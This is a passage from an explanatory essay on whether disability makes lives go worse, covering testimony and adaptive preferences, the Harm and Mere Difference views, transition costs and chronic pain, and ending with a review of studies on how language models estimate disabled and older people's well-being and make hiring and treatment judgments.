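Barnes adds that the same reasoning would let people dismiss the testimony of women who are happy to be women, or gay people who are happy to be gay. Marsh thinks this proves less than it seems to, because sceptics can answer that they use the argument only where they have some reason to think a condition is bad, and that being gay is not such a condition. Barnes also argues that people have often been wrong about the well-being of minorities and should therefore distrust their intuitions about disability. Marsh replies that a hermit with no capacity or desire for relationships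 could make the same argument, and many people would still think the hermit was missing something.

Given these comparisons, the sceptic needs a reason to doubt disabled people's testimony that does not apply equally to parents, refugees and herself. The comparisons do not show that no such reason exists.

Marsh's own argument makes this burden heavier, because everyone adapts to failure, illness and bereavement, and most people are biased towards optimism. If adaptation discredits disabled people's reports, it should cast doubt on everyone's. The sceptic could accept this and still believe that disabled people are worse off, since if everybody overrates their life by one point, the difference between disabled and non-disabled people stays the same. But to argue that the true difference is larger than the difference in ratings, she has to show that disabled people overrate their lives by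 more than others do. The studies of patients offer little evidence of this, since people with diabetes or emphysema rated unrelated misfortunes no more generously than healthy people did.

### When disbelief is unjust

Barnes also says that people who dismiss disabled people's testimony commit testimonial injustice, a concept from Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007). This occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility, for example when police officers disbelieve a man because he is black. It is one kind of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a knower.

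Johnson's encounters with strangers fit the description well. People told her in the street that they would kill themselves if they had to live as she did. For a while she explained that she enjoyed her life, but she tired of explaining, because these people thought they could tell everything just by looking at her.

Not all disbelief is of this kind. In one of Marsh's examples, a person's brother, who has been blind from birth, says that blindness has not made him worse off. The person doubts him because he has never seen and so can't compare. That need not be prejudice, if the person is equally unsure about a sighted person who claims to know what blindness would be like.

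### Contentment under oppression

Accepting every report of contentment means accepting some that look false. A woman whose husband beats her may say she wants to stay with him, but most people would hesitate to conclude the marriage is good for her. Anyone who trusts Johnson but not this woman has to explain the difference.

Barnes suggests looking for "a clear disconnect" between a preference and the rest of a person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. An abused woman may say she is happy but dread the sound of her husband's key in the door. Begon finds this test unreliable. A woman who grew up believing that women should not hold jobs or take part in politics may feel no such fear, and people often feel anxious in situations they are right to prefer.

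Begon prefers a test from the philosopher Ben Colburn, which a preference fails if it depends on a cause that has to stay hidden from the person who has it. Suppose a woman gave up her plan to become a scientist and later realises that a sexist teacher had quietly undermined her. She doesn't share his opinion of women, so she can't accept it as her reason, and she may be better off reconsidering. If she had given up because she lacked the talent, finding this out need not change her mind. The fox fails the test because it could not go on calling the grapes sour once it realised that it did so only because they were out of reach.

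But a woman who sincerely accepts a complete set of sexist beliefs would pass this test. Begon answers that we have been using one concept for two kinds of preference, those that are a poor guide to what is good for a person and those that are a poor guide to what society owes them. A disabled student who avoids universities because they exclude people like her may be making a sensible choice, and her satisfaction with it may be real, but her satisfaction doesn't show that the universities have treated her fairly.

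This distinction answers much of Sen's worry. We can believe a beggar who says he had a good day and still think he ought to have a home. Similarly, we can believe disabled people who say their lives are good without concluding that they don't need ramps, assistants or pain relief.

According to Marsh, Goering thinks contented disabled people differ in relevant ways from contented slaves but does not develop the point. One likely difference is what other people have taught them. Slaveholders and domineering husbands benefit when their victims are content, and encourage them to be. Disabled people more often hear that their lives must be terrible, so someone like Johnson who says otherwise is resisting social pressure. But someone who has spent decades in an institution where the staff like uncomplaining residents is closer to Sen's examples, and we have more reason to wonder what she would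 say if she could live elsewhere.

Disability advocates sometimes discount disabled people's preferences too. At Princeton, Johnson opposed legalising assisted suicide, arguing that choice is an illusion where inequality is everywhere. She thought common reasons for wanting to die, such as dependence, confinement in an institution and being a burden, were entirely curable. She may be right about many cases. But if oppression can distort a wish to die, it can presumably distort contentment as well. Stramondo rejects blanket claims of distortion, whether they come from disability bioethicists or mainstream ones.

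### What would justify discounting a report

A good reason to discount what people say about living with a condition can't depend on the assumption that the condition is bad. An outsider's horror at the condition is not a good reason. The fact that people have adapted to it is not enough on its own either, since learning new skills is also a form of adaptation.

The clearest reason to doubt someone's testimony is that it conflicts with facts others can check, as when a man with dementia thinks he can still cook but there are burnt pans in his home. Even then, the conflict discredits only the claims that the facts contradict.

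A conflict between someone's testimony and her own moods or behaviour is also evidence against the testimony, though weaker evidence. If she calls her life excellent but reports feeling miserable whenever a researcher prompts her, hedonists in particular should trust those reports over her overall judgment. Riis and colleagues checked for this kind of conflict in dialysis patients and found that the patients' memories of their mood matched what they had reported during the week.

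Pressure and false beliefs are also reasons for caution. A patient may feel pressured if a relative writes down his answers, so interviewers should ask him again in private if they can. A newly paralysed man who wrongly expects to walk again may describe his present feelings accurately, but his report is a poor guide to how he will feel in five years.

What people say once they have more options also matters. Suppose a woman tells researchers she is happy in an institution, then moves into her own flat with an assistant and says she would never go back. Her second report would be a reason to doubt that the institution had been good for her, and to wonder about similar reports from people who still live there, but not to doubt people who say they live well with the same disability in their own homes.

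Marsh argues that when we are this uncertain, we have a reason to trust disabled people more, because wrongly disbelieving them risks causing them pain and showing them disrespect. But he grants that an overly positive view of disability could leave them with fewer resources and accommodations. Begon's distinction reduces this risk, because what disabled people are owed need not depend on how unhappy they are.

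Objective-list theorists don't need any of this evidence to discount a report of a good life if they can show that the person lacks something essential. They should be careful about what they call essential. Nussbaum's early lists of what people need to flourish included the use of all five senses, which ruled out anyone blind or deaf. Since about 2000 she has required only that people be able to use their senses, imagine, think and reason. She made this change to recognise how well many disabled people live.

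## Philosophical arguments on whether disability makes a life go worse

A woman who uses a wheelchair can be right that her life is good, whether it is better or worse than it would have been without her disability. Philosophers mostly argue about this comparison, which her testimony can't settle.

The Harm View is that disability typically makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Mere Difference View is that disability does not by itself make a person worse off, any more than being gay or a woman does. A third view, which we might call the variation view, is that the effects of disability differ so much between conditions and between people that no strong generalisation holds.

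### What the views claim

The strong form of the Harm View holds that a disability almost always makes a person worse off, and the weak form that it is more likely than not to do so. Neither form specifies how much worse off. An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* shows why the chance of harm should be considered separately from its size. Suppose two operations would each save a patient's life. The first leaves every patient with slightly stiff limbs, which lowers their well-being by 0.1 points out of 10. The second leaves 98% of patients no worse off and 2% paralysed and in severe pain, which lowers their well-being by 5 points. The average loss is the same, since 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. But the first operation harms every patient and the second harms only 2%, so even the weak Harm View is false of the second.

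For the same reason, the average losses in the panel studies don't show by themselves that most disabled people are worse off.

Defenders of the Harm View usually want a version that would hold even without ableism, because both sides agree that prejudice harms people. To test this version, we would have to compare a disabled woman's life in a society without ableism with the life she would have there without her disability. People disagree about what such a society would owe her, and we can't be sure how she would fare in it. *Disability and Well-Being* suggests a more modest comparison, set in a society that meets only the minimum that justice requires.

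Critics often misunderstand the Mere Difference View. According to *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?*, Elizabeth Barnes defines it as the claim that a disability makes someone physically non-standard but doesn't "by itself or automatically" make them worse off. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) accepts that disability tends to make lives worse in present circumstances, and that some disadvantages would outlast all prejudice. Her own limited mobility, for example, would put her at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society. But she denies that such disadvantages are systematically connected to how well a life goes overall.

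In *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, Crawley (2022) objects that Barnes argues against a view hardly any of her opponents hold, that disability automatically makes people worse off. Peter Singer called that idea absurd, since a disability might save someone from conscription into a dangerous war. Crawley thinks the best version of the Harm View is that, leaving ableism aside, a person is likely to be worse off overall with a disability than without one. This view allows that every disabled person could have a good life.

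Crawley's complaint is fair, but the version he recommends is so mild that some well-known critics of the Harm View, including Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman, are willing to accept it, though they question how much it matters. *Disability and Well-Being* concludes that philosophers disagree less than they seem to, and that many who describe their positions differently hold some form of the variation view.

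The variation view holds that a disability's effects on well-being range widely on both sides of zero, which is different from saying that disability is neutral. If a condition made 40% of people worse off, 40% better off and 20% neither, its average effect might be zero, but it would be neutral for only 20%. The view also allows the average effect to be negative.

### Fewer options

The most common argument for the Harm View is that disabilities take options away. A blind man can't look at paintings or drive to the coast, and having fewer good things to choose from is likely to make his life worse.

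Asch and Wasserman reply that people can reach the main goods of life, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure, in many ways, and that most people have more ways than they need. The blind man can get from music what others get from paintings. He doesn't need unusually sharp hearing to make up for his lost sight, because ordinary hearing already gives him more music than he could ever listen to.

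How well this reply works depends on how broadly we describe the goods. If the good is aesthetic experience, the blind man may lose nothing, but if paintings offer something that music doesn't, he loses it permanently. *Disability and Well-Being* acknowledges that nobody has a principled way to decide between these descriptions.

Barnes also denies that people with more options generally have better lives. Ebenezer Scrooge has far more options than his clerk, Bob Cratchit, and the swimmer Michael Phelps has more physical ability than the rest of us, but we don't assume that either man is better off. These examples show only that other things can matter more than options. A fairer test would compare Scrooge with a poorer man who was otherwise like him.

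A disability can also add options. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who defend the Harm View, think this trade-off is one-sided because a hearing person can learn sign language but a deaf person can't listen to classical music. Barnes calls their reasoning simplistic and points to writing on "Deaf Gain", the distinctive ways in which deaf people sense, communicate and socialise. She is probably right that someone who learns to sign at 30 doesn't gain everything a deaf person has. But this doesn't show that the gains usually match the losses, and she says the Mere Difference View doesn't depend on their matching.

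In the doctoral thesis *Physical Disability and Well-Being*, Crawley defends the argument from lost options and concludes that it appears to be sound. Disability advocates also rely on the claim that options matter to some extent. One reason to object to steps without a ramp is that they keep wheelchair users out of places worth going to. If losing options never made a life worse, the steps would be unfair but would not do that kind of harm. Asch and Wasserman's reply is more convincing as a claim that most people can lose some options without becoming much worse off.

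### A smaller margin of safety

Even if a disabled person does as well as everyone else today, she may have less to fall back on. If a blind woman who enjoys symphonies loses her hearing, she can't turn to sunsets instead, as a sighted person could. Philosophers call the protection that such alternatives provide welfare security.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person has *n* routes to some good, and each has a 10% chance of closing over the next ten years. If the routes close independently, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1ⁿ.

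| Routes still open | Chance of losing the good altogether |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 100% |

A disability that closes one of four routes leaves the risk at 0.1%, which hardly matters. For someone with two routes, losing one raises the risk from 1% to 10%. The real risks are probably higher, because routes often close at the same time. A woman who loses her job may lose her income, her friends at work and her sense of achievement in the same week.

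Much of this risk depends on society. A deaf man with a reliable interpreter has more ways to make friends and learn than one without, but he loses them if funding for the interpreter ends. Disabled people may also have to work harder to reach the same goods. That isn't clearly a loss, because the extra effort can be an achievement in itself, though it can also wear people down.

### McMahan's argument from combined disabilities

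In 2005 the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that if each disability were neutral, all of them together would be neutral too. But in his view, we can't believe that someone with every disability would be as well off as most people, or that prejudice alone would make them worse off. He thought they would be worse off mainly because of the effects of each individual disability. A person's other abilities can normally make up for these effects, but not when those abilities are missing too. He concluded that the bad effects are "largely additive", and that single disabilities are therefore also bad for people.

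The table suggests a different explanation. Closing the first of four routes adds 0.09 percentage points to the risk of losing the good, and closing the last adds 90. The combined effect is terrible, but nearly all of it comes from the last closure, so we can't infer from the extreme case that each disability contributes an equal share of the harm. *Disability and Well-Being* replies similarly, though without numbers, that some combinations of disabilities may be very bad because they leave almost no way to reach an important good.

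McMahan's argument still gives some support to the weak Harm View. In the table, every closure adds at least a little risk, so a single disability would be exactly neutral only if it also brought some benefit. But the argument is little help in estimating how large the harm is. It also gives us reason for caution about old age, because an 85-year-old who is blind and now losing her hearing may lose much more than we would expect from looking at a contented younger blind person.

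### Whether causing disability would be permissible

Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to blind a stranger. McMahan, Singer, Kahane and Savulescu have all used judgments like this against the Mere Difference View. They argue that if blindness were no worse than sight, blinding people should be as acceptable as curing blindness.

Barnes (2014) argues in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* that this objection fails. Blinding a stranger interferes with his life without his consent and risks his hating being blind. It also burdens him with having to give up one way of living and learn another. Similarly, it would be wrong to move a sleeping family to Portugal, even if life there is just as good.

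Kahane and Savulescu replied with a case that involves no interference. Someone is about to become seriously disabled without knowing it, and a bystander who could easily prevent it does nothing. The bystander seems to act wrongly. Barnes answered that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not.

*Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter* (Ness and Barclay, 2023) develops this answer. It starts from the idea of a high-impact trait, one that shapes much of a person's life. A thumb that bends unusually far back is not such a trait, because its owner would probably have had the same friends and the same job without it. Blindness usually is, so someone who goes blind has to rebuild much of their life. The benefits come slowly because people at first dwell on what they have lost and need a long time to learn braille, sign language or how to walk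 on an artificial leg. Lynley Adams, a teacher whose fractured pelvis left her in permanent pain, spent two years thinking about what she could no longer do before she came to enjoy her garden and discovered she loved writing.

Transition costs explain only part of the evidence. Ness and Barclay cite a study that followed 17 people with spinal cord injuries for four and a half years. Six struggled at first and then coped well, as we would expect if the cost were temporary. Five reported a high quality of life throughout, four reported a low one throughout, and two went up and down. The panel studies also found lasting losses after severe disability. Ness and Barclay attribute these to ableism, pain in some conditions, and some people never fully adjusting. But pain is a cost of having the condition, and an adjustment that lasts the rest of someone's life is hard to distinguish from such a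 cost.

If transition costs make it wrong to cause a disability, they should also count against removing one. Ness and Barclay accept this. They describe Mike May, who lost his sight at 3, had it restored at 46, and found the first months exhausting because there was so much to take in. They think losing a disability is often easier than acquiring one, because people usually choose the treatment, may be returning to a life they once had, and enter a society designed for people without the disability.

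Ness and Barclay also consider an adult who agrees to become disabled and somehow knows there will be no transition costs or other risks. In this case, they no longer think it would be wrong to disable the person. Many readers will disagree, but their reaction to such a strange case is poor evidence either way.

The hardest case for Barnes is a newborn baby, who has no career, language or habits to lose. Ness and Barclay admit that transition costs can't explain why blinding a newborn would be wrong. Their main answer is that parents don't have to maximise their children's well-being, so causing a disability or leaving it untreated is not always wrong. They grant for the sake of argument that disability makes people somewhat worse off. Their answer might therefore excuse some parents even if the Harm View is true, but it gives no reason to think the view is false.

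Kahane and Savulescu also imagine a pregnant woman who takes thalidomide for morning sickness, knowing that it will deform her child's limbs. Barnes agrees that this would be wrong. She points out that about 40% of the babies born with the drug's effects died within a year, and says the tragedy was not mainly that the drug produced disabled people. That is a good point about thalidomide, but Kahane and Savulescu could change the example to a drug that disables without killing. Barnes could still object that the woman is interfering with the child's development. That objection would not explain why a doctor should stop a natural process that was about to disable a foetus, and Barnes says the Mere Difference View by itself doesn't settle such cases.

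People find it wrong to cause disability, and the two sides also disagree about what this proves. Barnes suspects that people react this way because they already believe disability is bad. Kahane and Savulescu answer that philosophers routinely test theories against such reactions, for example when they reject utilitarianism because it might require torturing an innocent person. Barnes accepts this for most topics but thinks disability is different, because non-disabled people have a poor record of judging disabled lives. She is right that the strength of people's horror proves little, since anyone who exaggerates how bad paralysis is will also exaggerate how bad it is to cause it. But the evidence shows that outsiders exaggerate a loss that is real on average, so they may still be right that there is some harm.

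### When the disability is pain

Blindness and deafness, the usual examples in this debate, need not involve pain. In *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability*, Forsdyke (2025) tests the mere-difference view on chronic pain, where the pain is the disability. Barnes had compared the pain of some disabilities with the pains that come with being female, but Forsdyke answers that those pains are not part of what it is to be female.

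Forsdyke considers three defenses of the Mere Difference View, one of which is that pain can be part of who a person is. Barnes quotes LaSpina, who is proud to be disabled "with whatever pain there is", just as she is proud to be Italian despite the mafia. But more pain doesn't bring more of the benefits of disability. Someone whose pain is 9 out of 10 has no more access to disability culture than someone whose pain is 2 out of 10. Forsdyke also cites the philosopher Nadelhoffer, who has chronic pain and would give anything for a treatment, even one that took years off his life.

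A defender could instead say that the pain is bad but the disability that causes it is not. This reply works only if doctors can relieve the pain and the disability would still exist without it.

The last defence is that nobody can tell in advance whether a disability will turn out as it did for LaSpina or for Nadelhoffer. Forsdyke replies that uncertainty about one person is compatible with a clear tendency, just as winning the lottery is generally good for people even though it ruins some winners' lives.

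Forsdyke concludes that severe chronic pain is often a bad difference, that some other disabilities are mere differences for some people, and that we shouldn't apply either label to disability as a whole. Barnes can accept much of this, because she allows that particular disabilities may be bad for people. But a person with a particular condition can then learn very little from her claim about disability in general. Hiller, writing on the Blog of the APA, reaches a similar position from the empirical studies and calls it "Negatively-Averaged Disability Variantism", meaning that the effects vary but are negative on average.

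Hiroshima University's *Novel philosophical framework rethinks the ethics of disability* describes a recent paper in which Ishida, Sasaki-Honda and Sawai argue that a disability is harmful if and only if it interferes with the person's aspirations. On this view, a slight hand tremor would harm a concert pianist but not most other people. The view also answers Asch and Wasserman in some cases, because the pianist wants to play the piano and not just to achieve something.

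The proposal doesn't easily explain why severe pain seems bad even for a man with no particular ambitions. It also implies that a disability stops being harmful once a person gives up hoping for what it prevents, which brings back the worry about adaptive preferences. Its three proponents admit that they haven't shown how it would help with choosing between disabled and non-disabled foetuses, which have no aspirations for a disability to frustrate.

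It may be more useful to ask which features of a condition cause harm. Crawley calls this a "features-first approach", and his thesis discusses pain, a shorter life, transition costs, ill health and the loss of valuable options. Deafness from birth has few of these features, while a painful disease that gets worse every year may have all of them. An outsider who looked for these features would be less likely to treat the two conditions as equally bad, or to assume that a condition is mild because it isn't visible.

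### What an outsider can conclude

| View | What it implies about a disabled stranger |
|---|---|
| Strong Harm View | She is almost certainly worse off than she would have been, though perhaps only slightly |
| Weak Harm View | She is more likely than not to be worse off, by an unknown amount |
| Mere Difference View | Her disability alone is no reason to think she is worse off, but ableism or poverty may be |
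| Variation view | It depends on her condition, her character and her surroundings |

None of these views supports a guess that her life is bad. Even the strong Harm View only compares it with the life she would otherwise have had, which might have been excellent. As of February 2026, *Disability and Well-Being* supports only modest generalisations. Most disabilities greatly affect a person's life, and the overall effect may be good, bad or roughly neutral. The average effect on well-being is often somewhat negative in the world as it is, but whether it would still be negative without ableism is an open question.

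We can infer little about an individual from a modest average loss. In the earlier example of two bell curves of life satisfaction, disabled people's average was half a standard deviation lower. If an outsider met one disabled and one non-disabled person at random and guessed that the disabled person was less satisfied, the guess would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

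Some defenders of the Harm View also reject judging an individual's life by averages. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability: a welfarist approach*, define disability by the harm it does to a particular person in particular circumstances, so deafness could be an advantage somewhere extremely noisy. They say the well-being of the average person has no direct relevance to how an individual is doing. That goes a little too far, since an average is some evidence when we know nothing else about someone. But once a doctor has asked a patient about her pain, her work and her friends, the average for disabled people adds very little.

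Averages matter more when there is nobody to ask, as when prospective parents think about a child they might have. The parents should use figures for the specific condition, and for both children and adults, because the two can differ, as they do for cerebral palsy. Hiller criticises Singer for judging disabled people's well-being without adequately consulting such evidence.

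## Tests of how AI systems judge disabled and older people

A doctor or prospective parent with nobody to ask can now consult a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model is trained on enormous amounts of text but has never lived with any of the conditions it describes, so it is an outsider too. To find out whether it makes the same error as other outsiders, researchers would need to compare its estimate of the quality of life with a condition to the public's estimate and to the answers of people who have the condition, all on the same scale. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Existing tests cover parts of the problem, and most used models that newer ones have replaced.

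These tests also look for different faults. A model might describe a paralysed woman in gloomy language, estimate her life satisfaction at 3 when she would say 7, or advise against treating her pneumonia. One fault doesn't imply another. A reply full of words like "tragic" could still contain an accurate estimate. A model that estimated her satisfaction correctly could still rank her below other patients for an intensive-care bed because it predicted she would die sooner.

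### Guessing how satisfied people are

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the paradox. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. They gave four models facts about each person, including age, income, work, health and sense of freedom, and asked them to estimate that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all now out of date.

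People in poor health were less satisfied than people in very good health, but all four models predicted a bigger difference than the survey showed. They also exaggerated the effect of unemployment and underestimated how much satisfaction depends on income and on feeling free. Their error about health is in the same direction as the error healthy people make in forecasts about dialysis. But poor health is not the same as disability, since many people with severe impairments call their health good. Nobody asked human outsiders to guess from the same lists, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerated more or less than people would have.

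The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. A simple statistical formula was off by 1.37, though it had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers in the same survey. Errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. A model can therefore exaggerate how much poor health lowers people's ratings on average and still fail to identify the most unhappy people.

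Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models relied too much on associations between words. People often write about education as a mark of success, for instance, and three of the four models overestimated how much it adds to life satisfaction. To test this, the researchers used another AI model to write fake research papers about invented traits. In one set, people who listened to unicorn voices were more satisfied with their lives, and people with a dinosaur companion were less so. The researchers showed the models these papers, then asked about people with traits the papers never mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. They chose wording for these traits that fell between the unicorns and the dinosaurs in meaning.

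The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually as the wording moved from one end to the other, and the direction reversed when the researchers swapped which trait was good. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but the change wasn't statistically significant. If models treat disability like this, a phrase such as "confined to a wheelchair" could lower an estimate just because people use similar phrases about misfortunes. But the models had only the wording to go on, since there are no facts about life with a dinosaur, and a person might have guessed the same way. The experiment doesn't show that models ignore better evidence where it exists, as it does for paralysis.

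In September 2026, Powdthavee tested six of the newest models in this line of research, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories (*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, 2026). The profiles left out people's own ratings of their health, so we don't know whether newer models still exaggerate the effect of poor health.

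The study does show that these models make people look too similar. Among people in the same income group, actual life satisfaction had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The predictions varied 24% less than this for Gemini and 53–60% less for the other five models. Any prediction based on a few facts about a person has this fault, because it leaves out everything else that affects their life. But it would matter for a condition like locked-in syndrome. The happy and unhappy groups in the French survey were far apart, so a model that rated everyone near the average would be wrong about most of them.

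Powdthavee's study also used a method that would work well for disability. He took 2,000 of the profiles, changed only the person's income, and recorded how Claude Sonnet 5's prediction changed. It rose by 0.154 points for each step on the ten-step income scale. Researchers could instead add blindness or paraplegia to a profile, measure how many points a model's prediction falls, and compare the drop with the losses in the German and British panels.

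Some researchers have come close to this by asking models to answer as disabled people. Bombieri and Rospocher, in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, had models answer questionnaires as 200 simulated US residents, and found that naming a disability may shift the answers towards stereotypes. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, describe survey-filling research in which GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and two other models gave disabled characters less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. They treat this as bias, but disabled people do report lower life satisfaction on average, so the models were wrong on that measure only if they exaggerated the difference. Showing that would require comparing the models' answers with real disabled people's ratings.

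### Choosing between lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared a model with the public more directly in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They showed GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death and hardship at work. In a quarter of the pairs, one story also included a sentence stating that the person had been in good health before any final illness.

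GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about two-thirds of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 61% of the time. When the model answered immediately, the sentence about good health affected its choices 4.7 times as much as people's. When it reasoned first, the effect was 3.6 times as large as in people. This could mean the model overrates health, but the true effect on people could be anything from zero to nearly four times the estimate, so Abdel Haq and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from the comparison.

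A closer match would not have shown that the model was right, because the Americans in the study were choosing between lives they had never lived. A model that copied their choices perfectly would also copy their mistakes about illness. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether such models recover people's preferences or reproduce their biases.

The same problem would arise if researchers asked models for health weights. Patients seem to value their own health more highly than other people would, so a model that agreed closely with one group might disagree with the other. A study would therefore need to ask a model time trade-off questions and compare its answers with both the public's and patients'. No published study appears to have done this.

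### Tone and stereotypes

Much of the research on disability and language models examines how the models write. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) wrote 234 ordinary questions and nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability. For example, they wrote a question about how parents can support children's education at home, and a version about children with vision impairments. They put the questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They scored each reply for its tone, how favorably it portrayed people, and its quality, including factual accuracy.

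Depending on the model, the tone was at least 5% worse in 50–62% of the pairs when the question mentioned a disability. Even if mentioning a disability made no difference, the reply about disability would have the more negative tone almost half the time, because tone varies between replies. Panda and colleagues also compared average scores and found statistically significant drops, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. But they measured tone with a program that scores individual words, and it is hard to write a reply about hearing loss without the word "loss". Questions about hearing showed the largest change in tone of all nine types.

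The factual mistakes are more worrying for someone who relies on the answers. Models recommended captions to people who couldn't see and screen readers to people who couldn't hear, and one invented a credit card for people with mental health conditions. Larger models made fewer such mistakes, but their tone was no better. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the questions about disability were harder, since a question about teaching a blind child requires specialist knowledge that the ordinary version doesn't. Confusing blindness with deafness is also a mistake about equipment, and isn't evidence of how a model would rate a blind person's quality of life.

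Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) tested in *Who Gets Left Behind?* whether general advice from AI models covers the full range of disabled people. They asked 17 models 35 questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible, and counted how many of nine types of disability each answer mentioned. The averages ran from 44% of the types for a small Qwen model to 64% for GPT-4.1, though all of these models are now dated. Most answers mentioned vision, hearing and mobility, but few mentioned speech.

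A good answer doesn't need to list all nine types, especially since the researchers limited answers to a few hundred words. Their example questions also mention disability or accessibility, so the audit doesn't test whether a model accounts for disabled people when the question doesn't mention them. Researchers could test this by asking a model to help plan an office party and checking whether it suggests a venue with a ramp.

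In one test, by contrast, models wrote more positively than disabled people do. Bombieri and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral, all older models, write social media posts as people with disabilities such as blindness, autism or depression. More than 96% of each model's posts were positive in tone. Of 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people, 53% were negative. GPT-4o mini's posts showed no signs of depression even when it was told to write as someone with depression.

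Bombieri and colleagues conclude that models idealise disability. That may be true in comparison with the real posts they used, but people often go to online forums because something is wrong, and 204 of those posts came from a forum about depression. The models were also consistently cheerful when they wrote as people with no stated disability. The posts they wrote as disabled people contained more words associated with sadness, fewer associated with joy, and less about careers and entertainment. So the models portrayed disabled people as happy but a little less happy than others, which is roughly what surveys find. Word counts from invented posts are weak evidence that a model would judge the size of the difference correctly.

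Stereotypes about competence may do more harm than a gloomy tone. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports on a study in which five AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, wrote some 25,000 stories about everyday events such as crossing a street or going to a shop. In half of the stories, the main character had an intellectual disability. These characters tended to be younger, even when the researchers hadn't given an age, and they had more supervision and less say in decisions. Some people with intellectual disabilities need more supervision, so part of the difference may be realistic. But most adults with Down syndrome in the studies that Ijezie and colleagues reviewed wanted more independence, and a support worker who used such a system to draft care plans might overlook that.

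*Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) put 1,648 questions to GPT-3.5, a much older model. Some of the questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so a model that kept choosing the older person would be relying on a stereotype. This method could show that a model associates age with forgetfulness, for example, but not how satisfied it would expect an 80-year-old to be. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did include people's ages in their profiles, but the main errors they discuss concern health, work, education, income and freedom.

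### Decisions about jobs and treatment

The evidence on decisions comes mainly from hiring. Dash and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kamruzzaman and Kim in which models tended to rank job candidates lower if they disclosed a disability. *ABLEist* (2025) examined six models in 2,820 hiring scenarios that varied the candidates' disability, gender, nationality and caste. It also looked for subtler problems, such as treating a disabled candidate as an inspiration or a token. A model that ranks a deaf accountant too low treats her unfairly, but the ranking may reflect an assumption about her work rather than an estimate of how good her life is.

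Medical decisions bear more directly on the paradox. When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Some researchers have proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate the patient's choice from the choices of similar people or from the patient's own past statements. It wouldn't have to rate the patient's quality of life, which is an advantage because those ratings are a poor guide to the treatment people want.

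*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested a simple version with GPT-4, another superseded model. The researchers used the answers of people who had had cancer to create 50 artificial patients, each of whom made 48 choices between two treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, limits on health, and cost. In two of the four experiments, GPT-4 had to predict 20 choices that the researchers had held back. Real patients may be harder to predict than artificial ones. When Abdel Haq and colleagues showed people the same pair of life stories again four weeks later, only 74% made the same choice.

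A predictor's answers also depend on whose choices it learns from. Many of the emergency staff in Gerhart's survey would not have wanted treatment to keep them alive after a severe spinal injury, though nearly all the survivors were glad to be alive. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers might correctly predict what a newly injured man would have said last week but not what he will say in two years. Even with a more accurate predictor, doctors would still have to decide whether to follow his earlier preference or his likely later one.

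### How an outsider's view could get into a model

The most obvious way AI models could pick up outsiders' misjudgments is from their training text. Most people are not disabled, so non-disabled people probably wrote most of it. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) notes that models trained largely on internet text often reflect prevailing attitudes to disability, and cites research in which models portrayed disabled people as lacking independence. But the internet also contains disabled people's essays and forum posts, and research on the disability paradox.

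A model may therefore explain the dialysis study correctly and still underrate the mood of a particular dialysis patient. Powdthavee cites evidence of a similar gap, in which models were more accurate at describing how a population answers a survey than at imitating the answers. Asking a model only whether outsiders underrate disabled lives would not reveal this problem.

Developers also adjust models after the initial training, partly by having people rate their answers. If most of these raters are not disabled, they may prefer a reply that treats a newly blind man's life as ruined and offers sympathy to one that tells him how other blind people cook and travel. Raters could also make a model too optimistic by rewarding cheerful answers on every subject. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites findings that GPT-3.5 mostly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans, and that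 models' answers to international surveys leaned towards Western, English-speaking, urban populations. Either the training text or the raters could explain these findings, because the same groups may be overrepresented in both.

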